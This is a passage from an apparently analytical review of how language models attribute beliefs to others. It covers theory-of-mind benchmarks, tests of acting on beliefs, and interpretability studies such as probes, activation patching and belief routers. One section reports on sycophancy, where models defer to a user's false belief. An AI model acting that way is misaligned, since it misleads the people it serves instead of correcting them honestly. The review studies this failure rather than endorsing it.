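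The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. In a sample of 9,000 responses covering 18 ways of expressing a belief, 43% mainly checked whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, these responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the other responses. In one response, Gemma 3 12B had to say whether the user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. It wrote that the question was whether the statement was true, noted that the pope and the religion were both wrong, and answered no.

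Further evidence comes from "I seriously doubt that p", where models scored 69% when p was false and 54% when it was true. This makes sense if they were judging whether the user was right, because someone who doubts a false statement is right to do so. If they simply had trouble with false statements, they should have done worse when p was false. Nguyen and Salim call the underlying problem task confusion, and their evidence for it is good.

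Their largest difference between true and false statements, 50 points, was for "I vaguely remember that p". This result is harder to interpret because "remember" usually implies that what follows is true. A model that says the user can't remember something that never happened is using the word in an ordinary sense, so it seems too strict to count this as a failure to represent the user's belief.

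The word "really" also affects accuracy. Dolan reports that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6% when the question was "Do I really believe that p?" Flan-T5-XL similarly had trouble with "Where is the celery really?" in ToMi. "Really" can invite doubt about the belief or draw attention to the facts, so we can't tell how much of Llama's drop comes from misunderstanding the user.

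Models occasionally make a similar mistake with characters as well as users, although newer models rarely made it with James and Mary. In the Imposing Memory test, de Haan and colleagues saw a model treat a question about whether Hannah thought Abi had gone home sick as a question about whether Abi had gone home sick.

In KaBLE, the right answer to "Do I believe that p?" is always yes, a weakness it shares with FANToM's belief questions. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions in the list of options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not for the word itself. Their reminder could have made models more willing to say yes to anything. KaBLE already includes questions in which James believes p and Mary does not, but it asks only whether James believes it. Asking about Mary as well would add questions whose right answer is "no". A model that still did well with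 the reminder would then be distinguishing belief from disbelief rather than just agreeing more often.

Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed models, and each of their tests was a single exchange. Their study therefore doesn't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do, or whether the reminder would keep working over a long conversation.

### Confirming a belief without agreeing with it

Models can also make the opposite mistake and defer to a user's false belief, which researchers call sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this happens when a model gives the user's assertion more weight than the evidence supports. They found that models also revise their answers in response to claims from other sources, and that they still defer to users when the user's approval isn't at stake. Reducing sycophancy could therefore make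 models worse at updating on new information, which is usually useful.

A model can avoid both mistakes by saying "Yes, you believe that," which acknowledges the belief without agreeing that it is true. In Zou's example, the model could say that he believes people use 10% of their brains, then explain that this is a myth. KaBLE allows only the answers yes, no or undeterminable, which may lead a model trained to correct errors to choose no. That format wouldn't explain ChatGPT's answer in Zou's example, because ChatGPT was free to say both things.

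*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined models' free-form answers to users who make false statements while looking for information. In several languages, the models often mixed corrections with affirming phrases and indirect language. A study with 300 crowdworkers found that the structure and wording of a correction affected how well it changed people's factual beliefs. A tutor that tells a student "Yes, you believe that" about a false belief should therefore also say clearly that the belief is wrong.

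## Testing whether a model uses the beliefs it reports

People usually work out what someone believes for a purpose, such as predicting what that person will do or deciding what to tell them. A model could answer every belief question correctly, even in altered stories, and still ignore the belief when another task depends on it. The Sally–Anne question asks for a prediction, but the answer is just the place where Sally thinks the marble is. Newer tests require a further step, and some put the model into the story and score what it does. Van Duijn and colleagues call the difference between reporting a belief and acting on it the "knowing-doing gap".

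### Predicting and judging what people do

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, use stories of only two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

- Awareness: is Mary likely to be aware of the mold? (no)
- Behavior: will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (pay)
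- Judgment: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (yes)

The stories avoid words like "sees" and "believes", so a model has to infer that Mary can't see into a closed can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators accepted. The scores below come from the version revised in March 2026. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on each question.

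| Model | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
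| o1-preview (reasoning) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

All the models except GPT-3.5 almost always said that characters like Mary were unaware. But they often predicted that she would report the mold, and most of them usually said it was unreasonable of her to pay. A score of 10% is too low to come from guessing and suggests that the model judged Mary by what the reader knows. The judgment question is somewhat ambiguous, since "reasonable" could mean "a good idea, given the mold". But Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did.

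The reasoning models generally did better on judgment, but GPT-5 was no better at predicting behavior than GPT-4.5, which doesn't reason before answering. Setting o1 to high effort raised its scores by less than two points.

The high awareness scores are less impressive because a model can score well just by tending to answer "no". That answer is always right, since SimpleToM has no matching stories in which Mary knows about the mold. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 92% on awareness, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62%, probably because the smaller model had a stronger tendency to say "no".

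Gu and colleagues also tried helping three of the models. One method added the awareness question and the model's own answer to the prompt as a reminder. Another told the model to think step by step.

| Model | Behavior: no help | Behavior: reminder | Behavior: step by step | Judgment: no help | Judgment: reminder | Judgment: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5% | 82.8% | 62.8% | 15.3% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
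| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.2% | 89.5% | 57.2% | 10.0% | 25.8% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% | 96.9% | 77.2% | 24.9% | 84.1% | 39.4% |

The reminder contained only what the model had already inferred, yet it raised the behavior scores by about 30 points. These models could use the character's ignorance to predict behavior, but often did so only when the prompt pointed it out. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had little effect.

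Thinking step by step helped less, because a model can reason at length about the wrong thing. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox toward the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbor would put safety first, keep away and call animal control, but its reasoning left out how the neighbor could have known about the snake.

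### Predicting another player and adapting to one

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. They argue that most tests of language models measure only the first. The distinction hardly matters for people, because we can assume that someone who expects something to happen will act accordingly. We can't assume this of language models, since a model's answers to different questions about the same situation need not come from the same reasoning.

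Their main example is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0, and a loss −1. They measure literal theory of mind by how often the model predicts the opponent's move, and functional theory of mind by regret, the number of points the model loses compared with the best possible play:

regret = Σ_t (r*_t − r_t)

Here r_t is the model's score in round t, and r*_t is what the best player would have scored. Against an opponent who always plays Rock, the best player scores 1 point per round by playing Paper. Random play averages 0, so its regret is 1 per round.

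| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 70B almost always predicted the next move correctly but played barely better than chance. The distilled DeepSeek model, a reasoning model, played almost perfectly, although it often predicted the wrong move when asked. It did much worse against opponents whose moves depended on its own, with a regret of 0.91 per round.

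These results show that a model can predict an opponent's moves well but respond badly, or respond well despite predicting badly. They provide little evidence about beliefs, because an opponent who always plays Rock has no relevant beliefs to work out, and a program that counts moves can predict the next one. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since their definitions concern behavior and don't require any representation of a mind.

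Riemer and colleagues call existing tests "broken", which is fair if someone uses the scores to decide whether a model is ready to act on its own. But the tests can still show whether a model is able to work out what someone believes. Riemer and colleagues themselves say that literal theory of mind is enough when a person only wants insights from a model and will make the decisions.

### Acting to create a belief

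*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) tested beliefs more directly by adapting ExploreToM, the story-generating program described earlier, so that the model has to make a character believe something. For example, the goal might be for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe the laptop is in the break room when it is in the reception. The model can move people and objects but can't tell anyone anything. One solution is to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to the reception.

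Each task also has a question-answering version. The program generates a story in which the goals come true, and the model answers a question about each part, such as where Olivia thinks the laptop is. It passes only if it gets every answer right. Of the 600 tasks, 440 involve a false belief. These percentages are calculated from the counts and differences that Slater and colleagues report.

| | Answering, false belief | Acting, false belief | Acting, true belief |
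|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 88% |
| People | – | 55% | 89% |

The two Haiku models' results show why the tasks need to include false beliefs. A model can often create a true belief just by putting everyone and everything in the right place, because people notice what is in the room with them. To create a false belief, it has to control what someone doesn't see, and the Haiku models almost never managed that.

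Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could usually answer questions about false beliefs but created such beliefs much less often. Slater and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.13 for Sonnet 4.5, so its odds of passing a false-belief task were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it answered questions. The ratio from the raw counts is about a fifth, based on 355 passes and 85 failures when answering, and 209 passes and 231 failures when acting. The published ratio comes from a statistical model that adjusts for variables such as the number of goals, and in which acting makes false-belief tasks harder by the same extra factor for every language model.

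GPT-5 did about as well when answering questions as when acting, with no significant difference (p = 0.33), but it passed many tasks in only one version. When acting, it succeeded at 74 (73%) of the 102 tasks where it had failed the questions, compared with 82% of the tasks where it had passed them. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have made them better at problems presented that way. GPT-5 could also choose its own moves when acting, and these may have been easier to follow than the program's story.

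People scored lower than GPT-5 and higher than Sonnet 4.5, though the difference from Sonnet 4.5 was not statistically significant. The 40 participants were recruited online and had first passed two practice tasks. They dragged characters around a map instead of typing commands, because people in a pilot study had done unexpectedly badly with text alone. The comparison with models is therefore only approximate.

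### Deciding when to speak

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026), the model plays a game with a teammate and one or two opponents. It reads who enters and leaves a room and which objects go into which containers. It then learns which player will have to say what one of the containers holds. A right answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can tell a player what a container holds, ask a player, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point, so the model should tell its teammate only if the teammate would otherwise get the answer wrong.

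Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to choose without writing out their reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance (50%), but some newer ones matched the ten human participants on the tasks about other players. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all the tasks.

Ackerman then looked more closely at seven of the more capable models, still without written reasoning. In one experiment, the models received a list of what each player knew or believed instead of the story.

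| What the model has to distinguish | Story | List |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate who is still in the room from one who has left and is now wrong | 89% | 98% |
| A teammate who has left and is still right from one who has left and is now wrong | 64% | 97% |
| Whether its own information is current or possibly out of date | 53% | 92% |

Six of these models also answered direct questions about the stories, and were right 99.7% of the time about what a mistaken teammate believed. So most of them could state the belief when asked, and could choose the right action when given the beliefs, but had trouble doing both at once. Jung and colleagues found something similar in older models, which could list who had seen what but didn't reliably use that information to answer a belief question.

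Some of the successes may come from a shortcut, which is to tell the teammate the answer whenever the teammate has left the room. A model that did this would score 100% on the first task and 50% on the second. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98% and 60%. GPT-5.2 scored 98% on both, so it must have considered whether the object had changed. The direct questions couldn't have revealed this shortcut, because Ackerman scored the belief question only on stories where the teammate's belief was false.

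The third task concerns the model's own knowledge. In one story, C puts an apple in a box. The model then leaves the room while the others stay, and will later have to say what is in the box. It is expected to ask its teammate, because someone may have moved the apple. When the models didn't write out their reasoning, none did much better than chance, and most of the seven scored exactly 50%.

But the scoring makes this result hard to interpret. The model loses half a point for asking, so it gains only half a point even with an honest teammate. Passing and naming the apple earns it a full point if the apple is still there, so passing is the better choice when the model thinks the apple probably hasn't moved. The models were also asked whether they knew for certain what was in the container, which is better evidence because points don't affect the answer. They averaged only 62%, so they seem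 to have had trouble recognizing that their information might be out of date.

### Choosing the same word

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, published in July, had two copies of a model try to choose the same word without communicating. In one game, one copy plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The expected choice depends on what the players know about each other:

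| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | stitches | It fits both jobs |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of sewing |
| Neither knows the other's job | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either job |

The prompt always includes who knows what, so models don't have to infer this from a story. Each of the 14 models played 90 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two conditions, but had trouble in the third unless it was instructed to think about what the other player knew. Most of the others made the expected choice in about 20–30% of the games where one player knew more. When neither player knew the other's job, they almost always failed without that instruction.

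In the games where one player knew more, that player often chose its own word or the shared one, as if the other player also knew its job. In many other failures, the model's written reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly, but the two copies still chose different words. If the written reasoning accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning, these cases suggest that keeping track of what each player knows isn't enough for the copies to choose the same word.

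The third condition is the least convincing. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the other player is a surgeon and choose "stitches". Rocca and colleagues haven't yet tested people, so we don't know whether people would choose "bicycle". The study also used only ten sets of words. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated them and judged the written reasoning, which may have given that model an advantage.

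### Planning and memory

Using a belief often takes planning, memory and an understanding of the rules, so a model might fail these tests even if it understood the beliefs. Bloom and German raised much the same problem with the false-belief test for children. In Slater and colleagues' study, people failed 45% of the false-belief tasks, even though they had shown in the practice tasks that they could create a false belief. Both people and models did worse when a task had more goals.

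The objection doesn't explain the SimpleToM results, because remembering two sentences and choosing between two answers takes almost no planning or memory. It explains the Rock, Paper, Scissors results much better. Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B which move the opponent was about to make, so the model didn't have to predict it. Its regret was still 0.24 per round, about the same as when it reasoned step by step without being told (0.21). The model's errors there came from choosing the wrong reply rather than from misunderstanding the opponent.

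In Ackerman's experiments, the more capable models did well once they had a list of what everyone believed, so they understood the rules and could choose an action. But seven weaker models barely improved with the list. On the task about whether an absent teammate was right, their score rose from 43% to 50%, even though they answered 79% of the direct questions about false beliefs correctly. Their main problem seems to have been turning beliefs into actions.

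Ackerman also made the stories harder by adding either irrelevant events or more changes in what people knew. Among models that could do the tasks without written reasoning, the irrelevant events made little difference, but the added changes in knowledge lowered scores. A general problem with remembering long stories would have lowered scores in both cases.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) was designed to rule out other causes of failure from the start. Its agents work together in a simulated house, where each has private information, can't enter some rooms, and can send only a few messages. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when they all had everyone's private information. Without this check, 51% of the tasks would have been physically impossible. After each task, the agents answer questions about what the others know.

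On the harder half of the 300 tasks, the seven models averaged 45% on the belief questions, but none completed any task in all three attempts. These figures aren't directly comparable because one requires three successes, but the gap is still large in single attempts, where the models completed about 5% of the tasks. However, the program that created this set worked mainly from examples that models had failed to complete, which favors tasks where acting is hard. On the other set, Gemini Flash completed 43% of the tasks and got 28% on the belief questions, and GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both.

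The check rules out trouble with moving around the house or handling objects, but not trouble with planning messages. When everyone has all the information, nobody has to decide whom to message or when. In one failure, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had put the object in the wrong one. It may not have realized that they needed to know, or it may have realized but planned badly.

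A camera version of Slater and colleagues' task, like the camera comparison described earlier for stories, could separate these explanations. The model would have to make a camera's last photograph show the laptop in the break room while the laptop was really in the reception, which takes the same moves as giving Olivia a false belief. If Sonnet 4.5 did much better with the camera, trouble with planning would be a poor explanation for its failures.

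## Looking inside the model for how it answers

Tests of a model's actions or answers score only its output, so a good score could still come from a shortcut. Some researchers have therefore looked at what happens inside a model between the question and the answer.

### The same answers or the same computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because they mean different things by it. Suppose a person sees an action A and infers a mental state M using some mental computation f, while a model infers M′ using f′:

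M = f(A) and M′ = f′(A)

Some researchers ask whether the model reaches the same conclusions as people (M′ = M). Others ask whether it reaches them in the same way (f′ = f). A program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table can give the same answers as a person without working them out the same way. If its developers add an entry whenever it fails, its score will keep rising although it never learns to multiply.

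Hu and colleagues also imagine a robot that an engineer has programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, in which an animal with a dot on its forehead sees its reflection and touches its own head. Passing wouldn't show that the robot recognizes itself, but the test could still be useful for animals. Similarly, a language model may pass the Sally–Anne test without having theory of mind, and the test could still be useful for children.

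According to Hu and colleagues, most of the evidence for theory of mind in models compares their answers with people's, while most of the evidence against it uses altered stories to show that models compute their answers differently from people. Both can be correct. They think researchers should concentrate on the computation, which seems right for anyone who wants to predict how a model will do on new stories. But nobody knows exactly what computation people use. We may have a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions and work backward from it, imagine ourselves in the other person's place, or infer mental states fairly directly from what we see.

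A less ambitious question is whether a model's answer depends on an internal record of what a character saw or believes. Researchers can test this without knowing how people do it, but they still have to decide which internal features would count as such a record. For that reason, Hu and colleagues warn that looking inside models won't settle the matter by itself.

### Reading internal states and swapping them

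Current language models process text in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to these numbers. Much of what the layers add comes from attention heads, small units that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. A layer may have dozens of heads. After the last layer, the numbers at the final token of the question determine the probabilities of the possible answers.

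Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the numbers inside the model, such as whether Sally saw the marble move. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the information is present in those numbers, but the model may not be using it.

To test whether a model uses a part of its internal state to answer, researchers run the model on two stories and copy that part from one run into the other. This is called activation patching. If the answer changes as predicted, that part of the state affects the answer. In the most convincing experiments, the predicted answer is wrong for both stories, so just copying one story's answer into the other couldn't have produced it.

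*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) points out that the results can also vary with the researchers' choice of prompt pair, the size of the part they copy and how they measure the effect. The method needs full access to the model, so outsiders can use it only on open models.

### Finding a character's belief in the numbers

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains, then trained probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B, a small model, to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

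Many attention heads carried information about what was true. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. Van Duijn and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents what Noor believes separately from what is true.

To test whether this information affects answers, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activity of selected heads in the direction associated with the character's false belief. The last column below gives the corrected belief score, calculated from their results.

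| Model | False belief | True belief | Both versions right | Corrected belief score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% | 95% | 31% | 0.28 |
| Mistral-7B, shifted | 66% | 85% | 58% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% | 73% | 37% | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-7B, shifted | 74% | 63% | 38% | 0.37 |

Random shifts had little effect, so these directions affect the answers. Mistral became better at distinguishing characters who saw the swap from those who didn't. The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker, because the model hardly improved at getting both versions of a story right.

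Before the shift, Mistral got two-thirds of the false-belief questions wrong, even though a probe could recover the character's belief from some of its attention heads. So a wrong answer to a belief question doesn't show that the model lacks information about the belief.

### Looking up what a character knows

Probes don't show how a model gets from a story to an answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out many of the steps in Llama 3 70B. In their stories, Bob fills one container with beer, and Carla then fills another with coffee. The model is asked what Bob or Carla believes a container holds, and the correct answer is "unknown" if that person couldn't know.

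In their account, the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. It stores the labels for Carla and her container alongside the coffee. When a question mentions Carla and her container, the model matches their labels to the stored ones, which lead it to the label "second drink" and then to the word "coffee".

The best evidence comes from pairs of stories. In one story the right answer is coffee, the second drink mentioned, and in the other it is tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the numbers at the final token from the tea story into the coffee story. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea". Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the coffee story. In those layers, the copied numbers evidently represented "the first drink" rather than "tea".

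The model uses another lookup of the same kind to account for who can see whom. When the researchers copied the model's state for a sentence saying that one character could observe the other, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink that the observing character would have seen.

This is good evidence against simple memorization, but the stories are easier than the Sally–Anne test. They state who can observe whom, and nobody moves or replaces anything, so a character who misses an event lacks knowledge rather than holding a false belief. Prakash and colleagues also found signs of the same mechanism in BigToM, which includes false beliefs. Each of their main experiments used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so the results explain its correct answers better than its errors.

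### "Anna believes the cup is blue"

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, July 2026) studies cases where a belief conflicts with reality. In one prompt, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is actually red. A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The researchers wanted to know where in the model these two answers separate.

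A search procedure found a small part of the model's internal state that controls which color it answers with. Copying this part from a prompt where Anna believes the cup is red into one where she believes it is blue changes the answer to red. The part found using belief questions was also 87–95% as effective on questions about reality, so it seems to store a color but not whether that color is Anna's belief or the truth.

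A different part, at the end of the question, makes that choice. The experiments copied this part from a prompt about another belief, such as one in which Ben believes a box is green, into a question that the model would have answered with the cup's real color. The answer always became the color that Anna believed the cup to be, never the color from the other prompt, which suggests that this part doesn't carry a color. A corresponding part for reality had the opposite effect. Using the belief part in place of the reality part, or the reverse, produced at most 28% of the effect.

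The researchers call these parts "routers". Removing the belief router from OLMo 2 7B lowered its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router lowered its accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing a mismatched router or a random part of the same size made almost no difference. The model therefore relies on these routers in normal use.

These prompts state what Anna believes, but the researchers also used prompts where the model has to infer a belief. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, so Carol should think the cup is blue. The model stored the color in much the same place as it did for stated beliefs. In the base models, the part that controlled one kind of belief was 74–97% as effective on the other. Switching which painter Carol saw changed the answer about 99% of the time, while adding a sentence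 about what someone saw rarely changed the answer about a stated belief. So inferred beliefs seem to involve an extra step that depends on what the character saw.

### Three places where a belief question can go wrong

If this account is right, a model can store both colors correctly and still give the wrong answer about Anna. When a prompt didn't specify belief or reality, as in "The cup is", the models gave the real color 75–100% of the time. A model with a weak belief router would therefore tend to answer fact questions correctly but give the real color when asked about Anna's belief, which would produce a belief–fact gap.

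A gap between belief and fact questions has more than one possible explanation. The model could lose track of the facts, fail to infer the belief from what the character saw, or infer the belief but still answer with what is actually true. Fact questions can reveal the first problem. Comparing answers when the belief must be inferred with answers when the story states it helps to separate the other two, because only the first case requires inference.

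The last two problems seem to be distinct. With a few worked examples in the prompt, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered 87% of the questions about who saw which painter, but it still couldn't reliably handle prompts where a stated belief conflicted with reality. On ToMi, a model has to infer the belief and then select it over reality, so GPT-3 could have failed at either step. KaBLE states the belief outright, so errors there look more like selection failures, although the model may also be correcting the user.

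The experiments on routers used open models with 7 or 14 billion parameters and short prompts about colors or materials. They show how a gap between belief questions and fact questions could arise, but not why any particular larger model has one.

### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

The belief router might not be specific to beliefs. A cup can also be green in a painting, have been green yesterday, or be green if things were different. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), the same researchers trained a router on one of these contexts and tested it on the others. It scored 0.71–0.89 across three families of models, where 1 means full transfer, and beliefs did not stand out from the other contexts.

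This suggests models treat "Anna believes" much as they treat "in the painting", as an introduction to something that may differ from reality. But the three models had only about 3 billion parameters each, and one was the Qwen model that had trouble when beliefs and reality conflicted. Larger models may handle beliefs differently.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

In November 2026, Sahin and colleagues similarly compared false-belief stories with photograph stories like those described earlier, and with a task without a story, based on the programming language Python.

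| Task | Outdated | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice drives away before Bob moves his food truck | Alice sees Bob move the truck |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture before the truck moves | The photographer takes it after the move |
| Code | `b = a.copy()`, and then an item in `a` changes | `b = a`, and then an item in `a` changes |

In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list, so `b` keeps the old item when `a` changes. `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too. Depending on the task, the model has to say where Alice would look, what the photograph shows, or what `b` contains.

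Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads in all. The researchers copied one head's output at a time from one prompt into another and measured

score = log odds after copying − log odds before copying

where the log odds compare the answer they expected the copy to produce with the correct answer.

To find attention heads that detect when a belief doesn't match the world, the researchers kept the answer the same and changed whether the belief was outdated. For example, in one story the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice seeing it. In the other, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. She would look on Elm Avenue in both cases. Copying an "outdated" signal from the first story into the second should make the model more likely to answer Juniper Lane, which is wrong for both.

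The heads with the clearest effects were in layers 29–35. When the researchers instead changed the answer and kept the mismatch the same, the most important heads were in layers 36–46. The earlier heads seem to track whether the belief is outdated, and the later ones seem to retrieve the answer. When the researchers changed both together, the sum of a head's two separate scores had a 0.98 correlation with its combined score. A second model, Gemma 2 27B, gave similar results.

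The researchers then compared the scores of all 1,920 heads between tasks. For the mismatch heads, the correlation was 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.90 between beliefs and code. Broadly the same heads were involved in each task, even when it was a line of Python. Most heads had little effect on any task, so these correlations depend heavily on the few dozen heads with larger effects. A correlation of 0.76 also means that the scores for photographs account for only about 58% of the variation in the scores for beliefs, so some heads may matter more for one task than for the other.

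### Where the signal transferred and where it didn't

The same heads could still carry different signals in different tasks. To check this, Sahin and colleagues took 22 mismatch heads and calculated how their outputs differed between outdated and up-to-date prompts in each task. They then used the difference from one task to shift the answers in another. The table gives the size of each shift as a percentage of the shift produced by the task's own difference.

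| Tested on | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The signal from photographs worked slightly better on beliefs than the signal from beliefs did. But the signal from code had little effect on photographs, and neither of the other signals had more than 39% of the full effect on code. Mixing up the signals between heads almost eliminated the effect, so the partial transfers aren't just the result of disturbing the model. The three tasks share part of a signal, but not enough to say that they all use the same mechanism.

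In another experiment, the researchers changed the signal just before the later heads used it. These heads then attended more to the other location, as expected if the signal directs their attention. The answers changed less often than the attention did. In false-belief stories, accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%. In true-belief stories, it fell from 93% to 64%, while a random change of the same size lowered it to 86%. The signal probably influences the answer through other routes too, and it doesn't determine it alone.

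The stories always mention the outdated location first, so a signal meaning "outdated" looks the same as one meaning "first location". This matters because some models favor the first location. The researchers separated the two possibilities using code, where the heads' outputs followed copying much more closely than position. Copying the heads' outputs also still shifted the answers when the position of the right answer was fixed. These results make a preference for the first location a less likely explanation, but the researchers didn't run the same check on stories.

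### Whether general machinery can amount to theory of mind

The shared heads are evidence that Qwen didn't simply memorize stories like Sally–Anne, because a memorized story wouldn't help with photographs or Python. The model could still have learned a very abstract template, and the prompts all have a similar, simple structure.

One way to read these results is that the model has no theory of mind and only detects that a copy is out of date, whether that copy is a belief or a list. On this view, the model answers the question about Alice correctly without treating her as someone with a mind, and calling this theory of mind would be like saying a program understands photographs because it can compare two files.

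The other reading is that theory of mind can be built from general-purpose parts. People also use memory, attention and language to work out what Sally thinks, and we still count that as reasoning about her. The definition of theory of mind doesn't require any part to be used only for reasoning about minds.

I find the second reading more convincing as a point about definitions, but the experiments don't show that Qwen has the rest of what it would need. Knowing that a belief is outdated is a late step. Before that, depending on the case, the model has to work out that Alice can't see the truck, that a photograph keeps the scene from when it was taken, or that `.copy()` makes a separate list. If anything in the model is specific to minds, it could well be in the step that works out what Alice knows, which Sahin and colleagues didn't trace. They accept that other parts of the model may be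 specific to beliefs.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, provide some evidence that separate parts of a model answer belief questions and fact questions. Their system of AI agents, built to carry out research on language models, studied prompts where someone's stated belief conflicts with a fact. In Pythia-1B, a small model, disabling one attention head lowered accuracy on belief questions from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on fact questions stayed at 71%. Disabling three other heads lowered accuracy on fact questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on belief questions to 100%.

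These heads could be specific to beliefs. But the prompt states the belief, whereas the model has to recall the fact from its training, so the first head may just help the model repeat what the prompt says. Replacing "James believes" with "the sign says" would help test this. If disabling the head did just as much damage with signs, it would be another part that isn't specific to beliefs.

### The comparison with the brain

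Sahin and colleagues contrast their results with research suggesting that people have more specialized mechanisms. The right temporo-parietal junction, a region toward the back of the brain, responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about false photographs. *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* found more activity during the belief stories in this region and several others among 462 adults without autism, and a similar pattern in autistic adults.

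Researchers disagree about how specialized the brain region is. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* describes work that links it to both mental and non-mental perspectives. A nearby area helps redirect attention after something unexpected happens. An earlier study had suggested that attention and theory of mind use the same area, but Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) used more detailed scans and reported two distinct areas in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*.

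The brain studies and the model experiments also measure different things. A scan shows where activity is greater for beliefs than for photographs, while copying a head's output tests whether that head affects the answer. Two tasks could use most of the same components and still activate some of them to different degrees. The contrast therefore suggests, but doesn't show, that people and models solve the task in fundamentally different ways.

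### Whose belief is outdated

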